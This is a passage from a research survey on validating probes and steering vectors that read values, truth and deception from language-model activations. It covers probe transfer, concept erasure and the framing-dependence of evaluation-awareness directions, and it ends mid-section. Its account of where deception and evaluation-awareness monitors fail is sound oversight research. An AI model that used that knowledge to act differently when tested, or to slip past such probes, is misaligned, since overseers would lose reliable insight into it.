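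At *s* = 0, 1 and 2, the correlation is 0, 0.45 and 0.71, and the AUROC is 0.50, 0.76 and 0.92. At these points, the AUROC is roughly 0.5 plus 0.56 times the correlation. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte proved the general relationship and tested it on 24 datasets about truthfulness, gender and standard language tasks. The covariance-weighted cosine accounted for more than 93% of the variation in transfer AUROC in every condition, including the 98% that the earlier truthfulness study had found, whereas the plain cosine accounted for as little as 6%. A version that used the variance of each coordinate but ignored the covariances accounted for almost none of the variation on the standard language tasks.

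The tight fit is partly arithmetic, since a nearly perfect probe for B nearly reproduces B's labels. Good transfer and a high correlation with such a probe are therefore a single piece of evidence. The fit also depends on how the probes are built, and it dropped to 79% for difference-of-means probes, which may be far from the best classifier. The correlation formula still holds for these probes, but its link to transfer is weaker.

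A probe's failure to transfer doesn't prove that two traits have nothing in common. A probe trained on one dataset may rely on a feature specific to that dataset and miss a direction that would work on both. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their datasets did well on each, even where probes trained on single datasets had transferred badly. A probe that transfers well may still measure something besides its target. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) points out that a score can have an AUROC of 1 even when it mixes the target with a smaller amount of something else.

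### The test inputs have to separate the traits

A correlation between two probes also depends on which inputs they score. Suppose one probe measures honesty perfectly and another measures truth perfectly. Their scores correlate at 0 on a test set with equal numbers of honest true answers, honest false answers, dishonest true answers and dishonest false answers. If half the answers are honest, half are true, and 90% are either both or neither, the same probes correlate at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Someone who saw only the 0.8 might wrongly conclude that the probes were redundant.

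The remedy is to include enough inputs with every combination of the traits. For honesty and truth, this requires answers that are honest but false and answers that are dishonest but true, which lie-detection researchers usually discard. For sycophancy, it requires users who are correct as well as users who are mistaken.

Even with good crossing, comparisons between probes for the *same* trait remain somewhat ambiguous. If two probes each reach an AUROC of 0.92 (*s* = 2) but make unrelated errors, their scores still correlate at 0.5 over a balanced set of positive and negative examples, because both tend to score the positives higher. This overall correlation measures how far the probes agree. To find out whether they share anything besides the label, such as their mistakes, a researcher can compute the correlation separately within the positives and within the negatives. In this example,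 it would be 0 in both groups.

A researcher with only one probe can still ask whether it measures the wrong trait. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, develops a test for this situation. Her example from medicine is a tool for diagnosing depression that might really detect anxiety. For an honesty probe, the test would run as follows:

1. Label the same inputs for honesty and for truth.
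2. Convert the probe's score into a probability of honesty, and separately into a probability of truth, so that neither label has an advantage from being more common.
3. Measure the average prediction error, or loss, for each label.
4. Test whether the loss for truth is reliably higher than the loss for honesty.

If the probe passes Coston's test, it predicts honesty better than truth. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the probe may predict both equally well or there may be too little data to show a difference. In an admissions example, the test showed that an algorithm predicted its intended outcome better than it predicted gender, but could not show the same for race. For probes, the test has little power when the labels nearly coincide. If honesty and truth match in 900 of 1,000 answers, almost all the evidence comes from the other 100. A probe can also pass by predicting honesty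 only slightly better than truth, while still depending heavily on truth.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) includes a simple table of this kind for concepts such as sentiment and subject area, with each probe tested on the labels for every other concept. Binary probes in two small models were almost perfect on their own concept and at chance on the others. Sentiment and subject area should be easy to tell apart, though. The probes also all use the same method, so the table can't show whether a second method would give the same results.

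### Erasing one trait and looking for the other

Another approach is to remove everything a linear probe could use to detect trait A, then train a new probe for trait B on what is left. If the new probe works about as well as one trained on the original activations, they contain information about B that does not depend on A. If its accuracy drops to chance, all the linear information about B was shared with A, at least in that dataset. The test should run in both directions, since A could be one part of a broader B.

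Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced to remove gender information from text representations, does the removal in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier for the trait, and call its direction *w*.
2. Remove the component of every activation that lies along *w*, replacing *h* with *h* − (*w* · *h* / *w* · *w*) *w*. The classifier now gives every input the same score.
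3. Train a new classifier on the altered activations and remove its direction too.
4. Repeat until no linear classifier beats guessing.

One round of removal is rarely enough, because *w* usually doesn't point along the difference between the group means. If the cosine between *w* and that difference is 0.30, removing *w* leaves the difference with 95% of its original length, and the next classifier can use it. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word representations to reduce a linear gender classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%.

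Each direction in the series is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, yet each classifier learns to predict the same label. Two probes can therefore both detect gender, or both detect honesty, even if their cosine similarity is 0. Ying and colleagues used this to extract several perpendicular truth directions from one model.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does the job in one step and changes the activations as little as possible. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, start from a theorem: no linear classifier can improve on a constant guess, by the usual measures of loss, exactly when all the groups have the same average activation. So the method only has to make the averages equal:

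1. Subtract the overall average μ and "whiten" the activations, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction.
2. Find the part of each whitened activation that lies along the direction related to the label.
3. Reverse the whitening for that part and subtract the result from the original activation.

For a trait with two values, where δ is the difference of means and Σ is invertible, these steps reduce to:

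*h*_new = *h* − [δ′Σ⁻¹(*h* − μ) / δ′Σ⁻¹δ] δ

The fraction is a probe score. Its direction, Σ⁻¹δ, is the classical linear discriminant, which allows for noise much as logistic regression does. The formula uses that direction to measure how much of the trait an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along the difference of means, δ. This reduces the gap between the two groups' averages from δ to 0.

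Erasure is limited as evidence because it can leave information behind. Linear erasure can leave nonlinear traces, and after the 35 rounds on word representations, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy. Information can also remain within subgroups, so gender may not be linearly recoverable across a whole dataset of biographies but still be recoverable among the nurses.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that, with LEACE, equal averages don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5 either. Suppose every positive example scores 1, while 90% of negatives score 0 and the other 10% score 10. Both groups average 1, but a random positive outranks a random negative 90% of the time. The eraser's guarantee also covers only the data used to fit it. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) recommends separate data for fitting the eraser, training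 the new probe and testing it.

Correlated labels are a problem for erasure tests, as they are for score correlations. If honesty and truth have identical labels in a dataset, erasing one erases the other by definition. *MANCE* (2026), which tests erasure on 40 attributes of face images, checks the damage separately for the five attributes most correlated with the erased one and the five least correlated. The same precaution would help with value probes, because the values of greatest interest are the most likely to have correlated labels.

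Accuracy after erasure is also evidence about the activations, not the original probe. If a new honesty probe works after truth is erased, the model has separate information about honesty. But the old honesty probe may have ignored that information and relied on truth all along, which can only be checked with the old probe's scores.

### When the test-takers are models

Most work that applies psychologists' validity tests to language models treats each model as one test-taker, which is a problem because there aren't many models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 300 questionnaire items to 25 models, 30 times each, and compared the answers with human ratings of how the models behaved. The questionnaire's five scales were highly reliable (0.93 or more), but their correlations with the human ratings averaged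 only 0.09.

Verbosity, the best of the five, had a correlation of 0.40 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.70). Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Repeating each item 30 times makes a model's score more precise but adds no models. The 25 models are also not independent, because several come from the same developer and share training data.

A matrix needs even more precision than this, because its criteria compare correlations with one another. With 25 test-takers, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.2, so the crucial gap between 0.42 and 0.33 in the invented matrix of honesty, sycophancy and harmlessness probes would be too small to detect. With 2,500 independent inputs to one model, the standard error falls to 0.02. But paraphrases of the same question are not independent, so 2,500 answers to 20 questions provide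 much less information than 2,500 independent inputs would.

For example, in Contreras's results, models' self-reports on a responsiveness scale correlated 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. The two sets of ratings correlated 0.59 with each other. If a single trait explained all three correlations, the self-reports should correlate at least about 0.32 with the human ratings. The observed correlation is well below that, but with 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance.

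Correlations across models also tend to reflect whatever makes models differ in general. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) finds that a single component accounts for 47.1% of the variance between 50 models across 45 questionnaires. Probe scores may differ little between models. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) attributes only a small share of the variance in one published probe statistic to the model.

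One way to test more models is to create variants of existing ones. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) prompted or fine-tuned each of three base models into 73 to 89 variants and found three clusters of traits that recurred in all three base models. But the researchers chose which traits to induce, so the correlations partly reflect their choices.

### Has anyone filled in the matrix?

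Several projects have applied multitrait-multimethod reasoning to language models, but only to their outputs. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) built a multitrait-multimethod matrix from two personality questionnaires. They accepted a trait as distinct if its correlation across the two questionnaires exceeded its correlations with other traits by more than 0.40 on average. But both methods are questionnaires, and Contreras's results show that agreement between self-reports can reveal little about behavior.

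*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts three of Campbell and Fiske's considerations to 56 benchmarks by correlating the benchmarks' rankings of models. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layout for nine output measures, such as sensitivity to paraphrasing. The layout gives each trait its own methods, so it lacks the cells that reveal method variance, in which different traits are measured by the same method.

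No published study appears to have filled in a full matrix for value probes. In the nearest, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built five kinds of probe for each of three properties: deception, sycophancy and whether a situation is high-stakes. All 15 probes read the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. The five kinds combine two fitting methods with three ways of pooling tokens. They wanted to know which kind detects and steers best, so they tested each probe on examples of its own property. They did not correlate the deception probes' scores with the sycophancy probes'.

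The missing correlations would take little compute. Fifteen probes form 105 pairs: 30 that share a name but not a recipe, 15 that share a recipe but not a name, and 60 that share neither. The probes' scores could be correlated on a common set of inputs, as long as those inputs varied deception, sycophancy and stakes independently. Cosines would not work because the deception probes read layer 12, the sycophancy probes layer 19 and the high-stakes probes layer 20.

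Even then the matrix would have a serious gap, because Bajwa and Poesio trained all the probes for each property on a single contrast set. In the deception set, the system prompt calls the assistant honest or deceptive. In the sycophancy set, the assistant accepts or corrects a professor's claim. Agreement among the five deception probes could therefore come from deception or from those system prompts. Separating these explanations would take at least two contrast sets for each property, with the same styles of contrast set used for every property.

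## How much of a probe's direction comes from the way it was built?

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (August 2026), Valentin Noël held the concept, the model and the questions fixed and changed only the wording that separates positive examples from negative ones. The concept was evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model detects that someone is testing it. Evaluation awareness is not a value, but researchers build its direction with the same difference of means they use for refusal and truthfulness.

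The usual method contrasts prompts that suggest an evaluation with prompts that suggest ordinary use. In one pair from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), the user asks whether the model knows it is being evaluated, and the assistant answers yes in the positive example and no in the negative one. Many other prompts would fit the method equally well, and it has no rule for choosing among them.

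### Thirty-six contrasts for one concept

Noël wrote six ways of telling a model that it is being evaluated and six ways of telling it that it is in ordinary deployment, then combined them into 36 pairs. In one evaluation framing, the model reads that human supervisors are monitoring a trial. In one deployment framing, it reads that it is partway through a job for a user, and in another that it is chatting privately with an ordinary person. The task text was the same in every framing, so differences between the directions had to come from the framing.

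Noël tested ten models in four families. Directions built from the same pair of framings, but from separate halves of the task items, had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs of framings averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A shortage of examples can't explain the gap, because a direction built from a single item had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the one built from all the items.

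Only 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings. Another 39.9% was specific to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. If all the directions have about the same length, the cosine between two of them should roughly equal the share of variance they have in common:

- Two directions with the same evaluation framing: 0.273 + 0.399 = 0.67.
- Two directions with the same deployment framing: 0.273 + 0.315 = 0.59.
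- Two directions that share neither framing: 0.27.

Each direction has five counterparts of the first kind, five of the second and 25 of the third, so the weighted average is 0.37, which matches the observed value. Two research groups that write all their own prompts share neither framing, so the relevant figure for them is closer to 0.27.

The near-perfect agreement within a framing depends partly on Noël's design, which keeps the wording around the items fixed. In another researcher's contrast set, where the items vary in form, the direction from a single item had a cosine of only 0.14 with the direction from the full set, while the directions from two halves of the set had a cosine of 0.93 with each other.

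### The wording can reverse a trend

Studies of evaluation awareness often score each model by the largest distance between the probe's AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, then test whether that score rises with model size. The table gives Noël's scores for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Every row uses the monitored trial as the evaluation framing, and only the deployment framing changes.

| Deployment framing | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | Correlation with log of size |
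|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Larger models appear more aware of being tested with the first framing and less aware with the last. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Two earlier studies reported opposite trends, and both of their correlations fall within this range.

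A correlation across four models could easily be noise, so Noël measured each framing's trend on two halves of the test items. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for each half being shorter than the full test. The trends are therefore mostly repeatable properties of the framings. Two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, also showed both positive and negative trends.

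### Why more test items don't help

Noël analyzed the scores with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. The theory divides the variance in a set of scores among its sources. What researchers want to measure, here the model, is the object of measurement. Each choice about how to measure it, such as the framing or the sample of test items, is a facet. If several teachers grade students' essays, the students are the objects, and the teachers and essay topics are facets.

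A facet can shift every score equally, as when a harsh teacher lowers all grades by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of the students unchanged. It can also shift some scores more than others, as when a teacher marks down one student whose style they dislike. Statisticians call this second effect an interaction between teacher and student, and it can change the ranking. In Noël's data, differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores, much less than the interaction between model and framing. The smallest of the four models scored highest under 11 framing pairs, and the largest scored highest under 14.

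The generalizability coefficient estimates how well a ranking of models would hold up with new framings and new items. For *k* framings and *n* blocks of items it is:

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/*k* + σ²_mi/*n* + σ²_res/*kn*)

Here σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mw the interaction of model and framing, σ²_mi the interaction of model and items, and σ²_res the remaining variance. A coefficient of 1 means the ranking of models is perfectly dependable. With one framing and one sample of items, which is current practice, the coefficient was 0.018.

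Adding items shrinks only the terms that contain *n*. Noël's results imply that if the variance between models is 1, the variance from the interaction of model and framing is about 47. A study with one framing can therefore reach a coefficient of only 1/(1 + 47), or 0.021, even with unlimited items. Unlimited framings would remove the interaction of model and framing, but the interaction with the original items, about 0.85 after averaging, would remain. The coefficient would then rise to 1/(1 + 0.85), or 0.54.

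Noël estimates that reaching the conventional target coefficient of 0.80 would take about nine framings if models really differ as much as published scores suggest. Averaging over the framings cut the spread between the four models from 0.102 to 0.023, so they may differ less than that. Even all 36 pairs together gave a coefficient of only 0.257 after the analysis accounted for their reuse of the same 12 framings.

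Details that papers rarely report matter too. Noël wrote 12 versions of the measurement that all fit one published description but differed in, for example, which layers and tokens they included. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores. At one point in the project, changing how line endings were marked in a text file reversed the sign of a main result.

The 0.8% figure comes from four models of one family, and the equivalent share was higher for Qwen3 (3.2%) and OLMo-2 (13.1%). The figure also applies to comparisons between models, not to the directions inside any one model.

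### Meaningless directions can score well

The test items cause a further problem because those labelled "testing" are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while those labelled "deployment" are real user requests. The two sets differ so much on the surface that a classifier using only word counts separated them with an AUROC of 0.993.

Noël tested what a meaningless direction would score, using a published contrast set in which each pair contains the same question with opposite answers. Noël randomly flipped the sign of each pair's difference before averaging the differences, which keeps the examples and method but makes the labels meaningless. Across four models and two prompt formats, the resulting directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, they averaged 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other, both higher than the published 0.190. When two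 groups of prompts differ in many ways, almost any direction captures some of the difference, and picking the best layer raises the score further.

Noël then repeated the comparison for refusal, using the harmful and harmless requests that researchers commonly use to build refusal directions. Counting words separated those requests with an AUROC of 0.993 as well. Across 11 pairings of a model with one of the two concepts, the real direction beat the scrambled ones by more than two standard deviations in only three. This is weaker evidence against refusal directions than it sounds, because their AUROC was already close to 1.0 and couldn't rise much further. The refusal data show that the problem with easy test sets extends beyond evaluation awareness, but Noël used them only for this comparison, so they don't measure how much refusal directions depend on framing.

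*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tests the format explanation by varying a prompt's purpose and format independently. In Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured layout typical of benchmarks and failed to generalize to free-form prompts.

### Seven prompt formats for the same behavior

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) provide evidence closer to values in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They studied 36 behaviors of Llama 2 7B Chat, including personality traits, ethical and political attitudes, and potentially dangerous tendencies. For each behavior, they built seven steering vectors from the same questions, using prompt formats that differed in whether the answer was already filled in, whether an instruction came first, and whether there were five worked examples.

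With 200 to 500 training examples, drawing a new sample hardly changed a vector (cosine above 0.99), but changing the format could change it almost completely (cosines from 0.07 to 0.86). Vectors from all seven formats pushed the model toward the intended behavior on average, and none was clearly best. All were unreliable, since steering moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction.

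Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, adds that the effects of the different formats are correlated across behaviors, so a behavior that is easy to steer with one format tends to be easy to steer with another. This is some convergent evidence, but it doesn't show that two vectors change the same answers, because some behaviors may be easier to shift by any means.

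*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, vectors built with three kinds of cue in the prompt had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, but the vector for a fourth kind did not align with them. A vector trained on one dataset did not align with any trained on the others, but still changed behavior on a different dataset.

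### Twenty-one values, one contrast

A shared contrast can also make directions with different names almost identical. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *VIAS* when they tried to steer models toward 21 organizational values, such as innovation, integrity and confidentiality. Their data are workplace scenarios, each tagged with the values at stake.

The first method for building the directions used two prompts per scenario, one with instructions to uphold all the tagged values and the other with instructions to violate them all. The direction for innovation was the average difference between the model's two responses over the scenarios tagged with innovation. But a scenario tagged with both innovation and confidentiality could contribute the same pair of responses to both directions, and in every pair all the tagged values changed together.

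The 21 directions built by Mittal and colleagues had mean pairwise cosines of 0.91 to 0.94 in three models. Each one also had a cosine of 0.89 to 0.99 with the overall difference between complying and violating, so all 21 were in effect the same compliance direction.

The directions still aligned with a shared axis of complying versus violating when each value had its own 50 scenarios and prompts that named only that value, so reuse of the same responses was not the only cause of the alignment. However, the prompts for all 21 contrasts still told the model either to uphold a value or to violate it.

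Their solution was to remove the instruction to violate and leave out one value at a time:

1. Generate a response with a prompt that lists all the scenario's values.
2. Generate another with the same prompt, minus the target value.
3. Keep the pair only if a judge model finds that the first response complies with the target value and the second doesn't, and that both comply with at least half of the other values.
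4. Average the differences in activations over the remaining pairs.

The table shows how this changed the directions. Effective rank measures how widely they spread out. It would be 1 if all 21 directions pointed the same way and 21 if they were all perpendicular to each other. For the isolated directions, the table gives the mean absolute cosine, because positive and negative cosines could otherwise cancel out.

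| Model | Mean cosine, values changed together | Effective rank | Mean absolute cosine, values isolated | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.94 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 16.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.91 | 1.2 | 0.10 | 16.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.94 | 1.1 | 0.45 | 3.6 |

The values and models were the same throughout, so the high cosines in the first column came from the contrast. The low cosines are less clearly evidence of 21 distinct values. On Qwen2.5, only 384 pairs passed the filter, about 18 per value. Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples vary widely from sample to sample, though they tested a different model and other behaviors. Noise makes directions look more distinct than they are, so we would need to compare directions built from two halves of each value's pairs to know how much of the drop is noise.

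Steering also gave little evidence of distinct values. Mittal and colleagues steered toward one value at a time and divided the average change in compliance with that value by the average absolute change for the others. If the directions gave independent control, the ratio would be well above 1. It was −0.53 on Qwen2.5, −0.14 on Mistral and 0.45 on Phi. The negative ratios mean that steering toward a value slightly reduced compliance with it on average.

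The sum of the isolated vectors, used alongside a prompt that listed the values, raised the share of scenarios in which Phi complied with every tagged value from 60.5% to 72.6%. The gains on the other two models were smaller and not statistically significant. A set of vectors can therefore improve behavior overall even when the evidence doesn't support their individual names.

These cosines and Noël's suggest how a full matrix might fail Campbell and Fiske's third criterion. Directions with the same name but different framings had a cosine of 0.37, while directions with different names but the same contrast had cosines above 0.9. The criterion requires the same-name cosines to be higher. The two results concern different concepts and models, though, so they can't replace a matrix of honesty, sycophancy and harmlessness. They do show why, when someone reports similar directions for honesty,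 helpfulness and harmlessness, readers need to check whether the contrast changed one of these values or all of them.

### Two algorithms, one dataset

Researchers sometimes support a probe's direction by showing that two fitting methods produce similar directions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions from difference of means and logistic regression for honesty and compassion. Averaged over layers, the cosine similarity between the two directions for compassion was 0.99 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.98 in Qwen3.6 27B. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen.

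The mathematics of logistic regression helps explain both the agreement and the exception. With the usual penalty on large weights, the fitted direction satisfies:

*w* = *C* Σ (*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) *h*ᵢ

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability that the example is positive, and a larger *C* means a weaker penalty. Each example is weighted by its prediction error. Fitting the constant term makes the total error equal in the two groups, so *w* is proportional to the difference between their weighted averages. If the errors within each group are about equal, this is close to the difference of means. If the groups overlap, the examples that are hardest to classify count most and can rotate *w* away from the difference of means. Herbster and colleagues likewise attribute the lower figure to overlap between Qwen's honest and dishonest activations.

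The two algorithms don't always agree closely, as the task-solving probes showed, but even a cosine of 0.99 between their directions is weak convergent evidence, because both use the same activations and labels. In the honesty set, the two system prompts are identical except for a closing instruction to report a past failure truthfully or to deflect. If the activations mostly reflect that instruction, both algorithms will find it.

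### The same trait under another persona

Many trait vectors come from pairs of system prompts that encourage or discourage a trait. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) does this for 240 traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic", using five pairs per trait written by a language model. Using five pairs should reduce the influence of any single wording, but it can't remove what all five have in common. In a sample pair for "evil" from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the evil character is described in three vivid sentences and the good one in a single plain sentence. If the other pairs were similarly uneven, the vector could partly reflect length or vividness.

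These vectors usually describe the model in its default role as an assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracts them again while a prompt has the model play someone else. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness changes with the persona, and the changes follow a consistent pattern across traits and personas. These changes also correspond to differences in how well the probes work and in what steering does.

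Persona is therefore another facet of the measurement, although its effect isn't necessarily an error, because a model playing a timid character may really represent assertiveness differently. Either way, an honesty probe built on the default assistant may work less well as a prompt moves the model away from that role, which is when a monitor would be most useful.

### A fuller validation

Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, come closer than most to the standard psychologists would apply, though they studied six occupations rather than values. They built a vector for each role in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B by subtracting the activations under the default prompt from those under the role prompt. Every role answered the same 90 questions, 15 from its own field and 75 from the other roles' fields. This prevents a lawyer vector from being merely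 a vector for legal questions.

They ran three checks on the vectors before using them to steer:

- **Stability.** They extracted each vector 30 times. When sampling made the answers vary, the average cosine between extractions of a role was still at least 0.90.
- **Separability.** They deliberately included similar roles, such as a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law. The angle between the average vectors for these two was about 50 degrees in Qwen and 37 in Llama, and every extraction was closest to the average for its own role.
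- **Consistency across domains.** They built one vector from questions in the role's field and another from questions outside it. In Qwen the two had a mean cosine of 0.79 for the same role and 0.37 for different roles. In Llama the figures were 0.77 and 0.55.

The last comparison resembles Campbell and Fiske's second criterion, with the two sets of questions as the methods, and both models meet it on average. The third criterion looks harder to meet. In Llama, the average vectors for the lawyer and the law professor are 37 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.80), which makes them about as similar as two vectors for the same role from different questions. This comparison is rough, because averaging over 30 extractions removes noise and raises the cosine. Both sets of questions used the same role prompts, so the study can't show whether a differently worded prompt would produce the same vector.

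Like the organizational values, the role vectors had a large common part, with between 36% and 84% of each vector's squared length lying along a direction shared by all six roles. Unlike Mittal and colleagues, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues could show that the specific part affected the model's answers. In Qwen, steering with the whole vector raised the share of answers that fully expressed the role from 9.3% to 32.0%, a gain of 22.8 percentage points before rounding. The role-specific part alone raised it by 16.9 points, and the shared part alone by 4.4. A random vector of the same size had no reliable effect.

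The Llama vectors passed nearly all the same checks but barely steered the model. The gain was 7.0 points when the model always chose its most likely next token, and indistinguishable from zero when it sampled its answers. In a wider search, none of 103 combinations of layers and strengths raised Llama's average role score above its unsteered level, compared with 37 of 70 for Qwen. A control vector for answering in French also worked in Qwen but not in Llama, so Llama's failure wasn't specific to roles.

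The researchers did not find out why steering had so little effect. Chen and colleagues had steered the same Llama model in 2025 with vectors that contrasted opposite prompts, so the effect may have been weak because this study compared prompts only with a default. Whatever the cause, a stable and distinct direction can have almost no effect on behavior.

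## Do truth, honesty and lie probes read the same thing?

Researchers have compared truth probes more thoroughly than probes for most other values, but they still disagree about whether a model has one truth direction or many. Marks and Tegmark (2023) made the best-known case for a single direction in *The Geometry of Truth*. They tested Meta's Llama 2 models on simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons distinguished correct from incorrect translations of Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy.

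Adding a direction learned from statements about cities to the activations of false translations also changed the 13-billion-parameter model's verdicts. The model began to treat the translations as true, and the change closed 85% of the gap between its usual verdicts on false and true translations. Subtracting the direction from the activations of true translations closed 97% of the gap the other way.

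Such a direction might only track how probable a piece of text is. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on probable and improbable text with no factual content. These probes did worse than chance on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in France", which are probable but false, so the truth probes were not just measuring probability. But steering with the difference of means from the same probable and improbable text still closed 70% and 54% of the gaps. Truth and probability are strongly correlated in the translations (0.95), so steering effects on the translations are weaker evidence for a truth direction than they first appear.

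*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed one way a truth direction could arise. If true statements tend to appear together, a model can predict text better by tracking whether the text so far is true. Their one-layer toy model first memorized individual facts and then, much more slowly, learned to separate true from false.

### The trouble with "not"

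Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that some truth probes fail when statements are negated. They rebuilt an earlier type of truth probe, a small neural network, on a 33-billion-parameter Llama model. At the last layer, the probe classified scientific facts with 83% accuracy. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53%.

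Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explained the failure with two directions instead of one. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In simplified form:

activation ≈ average + τ · *t*_G + τ · *p* · *t*_P

Here *t*_G is a general truth direction, and *t*_P is a direction whose relation to truth reverses when the statement contains "not". True and false affirmative statements differ along *t*_G + *t*_P, while true and false negated statements differ along *t*_G − *t*_P. If *t*_G and *t*_P are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between these two differences is:

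(|*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|²) / (|*t*_G|² + |*t*_P|²)

The cosine is close to −1 when *t*_P is much longer, 0 when the lengths are equal, and close to 1 when *t*_G is much longer. Marks and Tegmark had seen all three cases in successive layers of one model. The direction that separated true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations in early layers, perpendicular to it in later layers, and the same in still later ones.

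In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured this change in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, *t*_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and *t*_G about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers *t*_G dominated. A probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, but did well on them in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is probably a transitional stage in the model's processing. A study may therefore find one truth direction or two depending on the layer it examines.

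In the same model, truth became readable later for arithmetic than for single facts, and the same was true of statements that require counting cities on a list. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the directions and helped probes generalize to factual statements.

The detector that Bürger and colleagues built from their two directions reached 95% accuracy on lies that a model told in more realistic conversations, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. But in a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger agreed that the general direction could still be a combination of other features, because nobody can test every possible change in the data.

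### Statements or answers?

Two later studies used larger collections of data and reached opposite conclusions. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone. It was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy to about 70% on kinds of task that were not in the training data. The variety of datasets mattered much more than their size, and the probe performed well with an average of only ten examples from each.

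Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, compared probes trained on seven question sets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Most probes transferred poorly, and most of their directions had cosine similarities below 0.5. The exceptions were similar tasks, such as two sets of general-knowledge questions, whose directions had a cosine above 0.7. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports lower cosines, none above 0.31, between directions built from science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models.

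These studies use "truth" for different things. Marks and Tegmark labelled statements that the model read, and they explicitly excluded correct question answering from their definition of truth. Azizian and colleagues labelled answers that the model generated. A probe trained on those answers may detect how certain the model is, and Azizian and colleagues describe their probes as a way to estimate uncertainty. A model can easily classify "Paris is in Egypt" as false and still be unable to judge whether its own answer to a hard mathematics problem is right. So a low correlation between the two kinds of probe would not show that a model represents the truth of statements in several ways, because the probes could be measuring two constructs that share a name (a jingle).

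Low cosines alone are weak evidence of separate constructs, so the transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues found matter more than the angles between their directions.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

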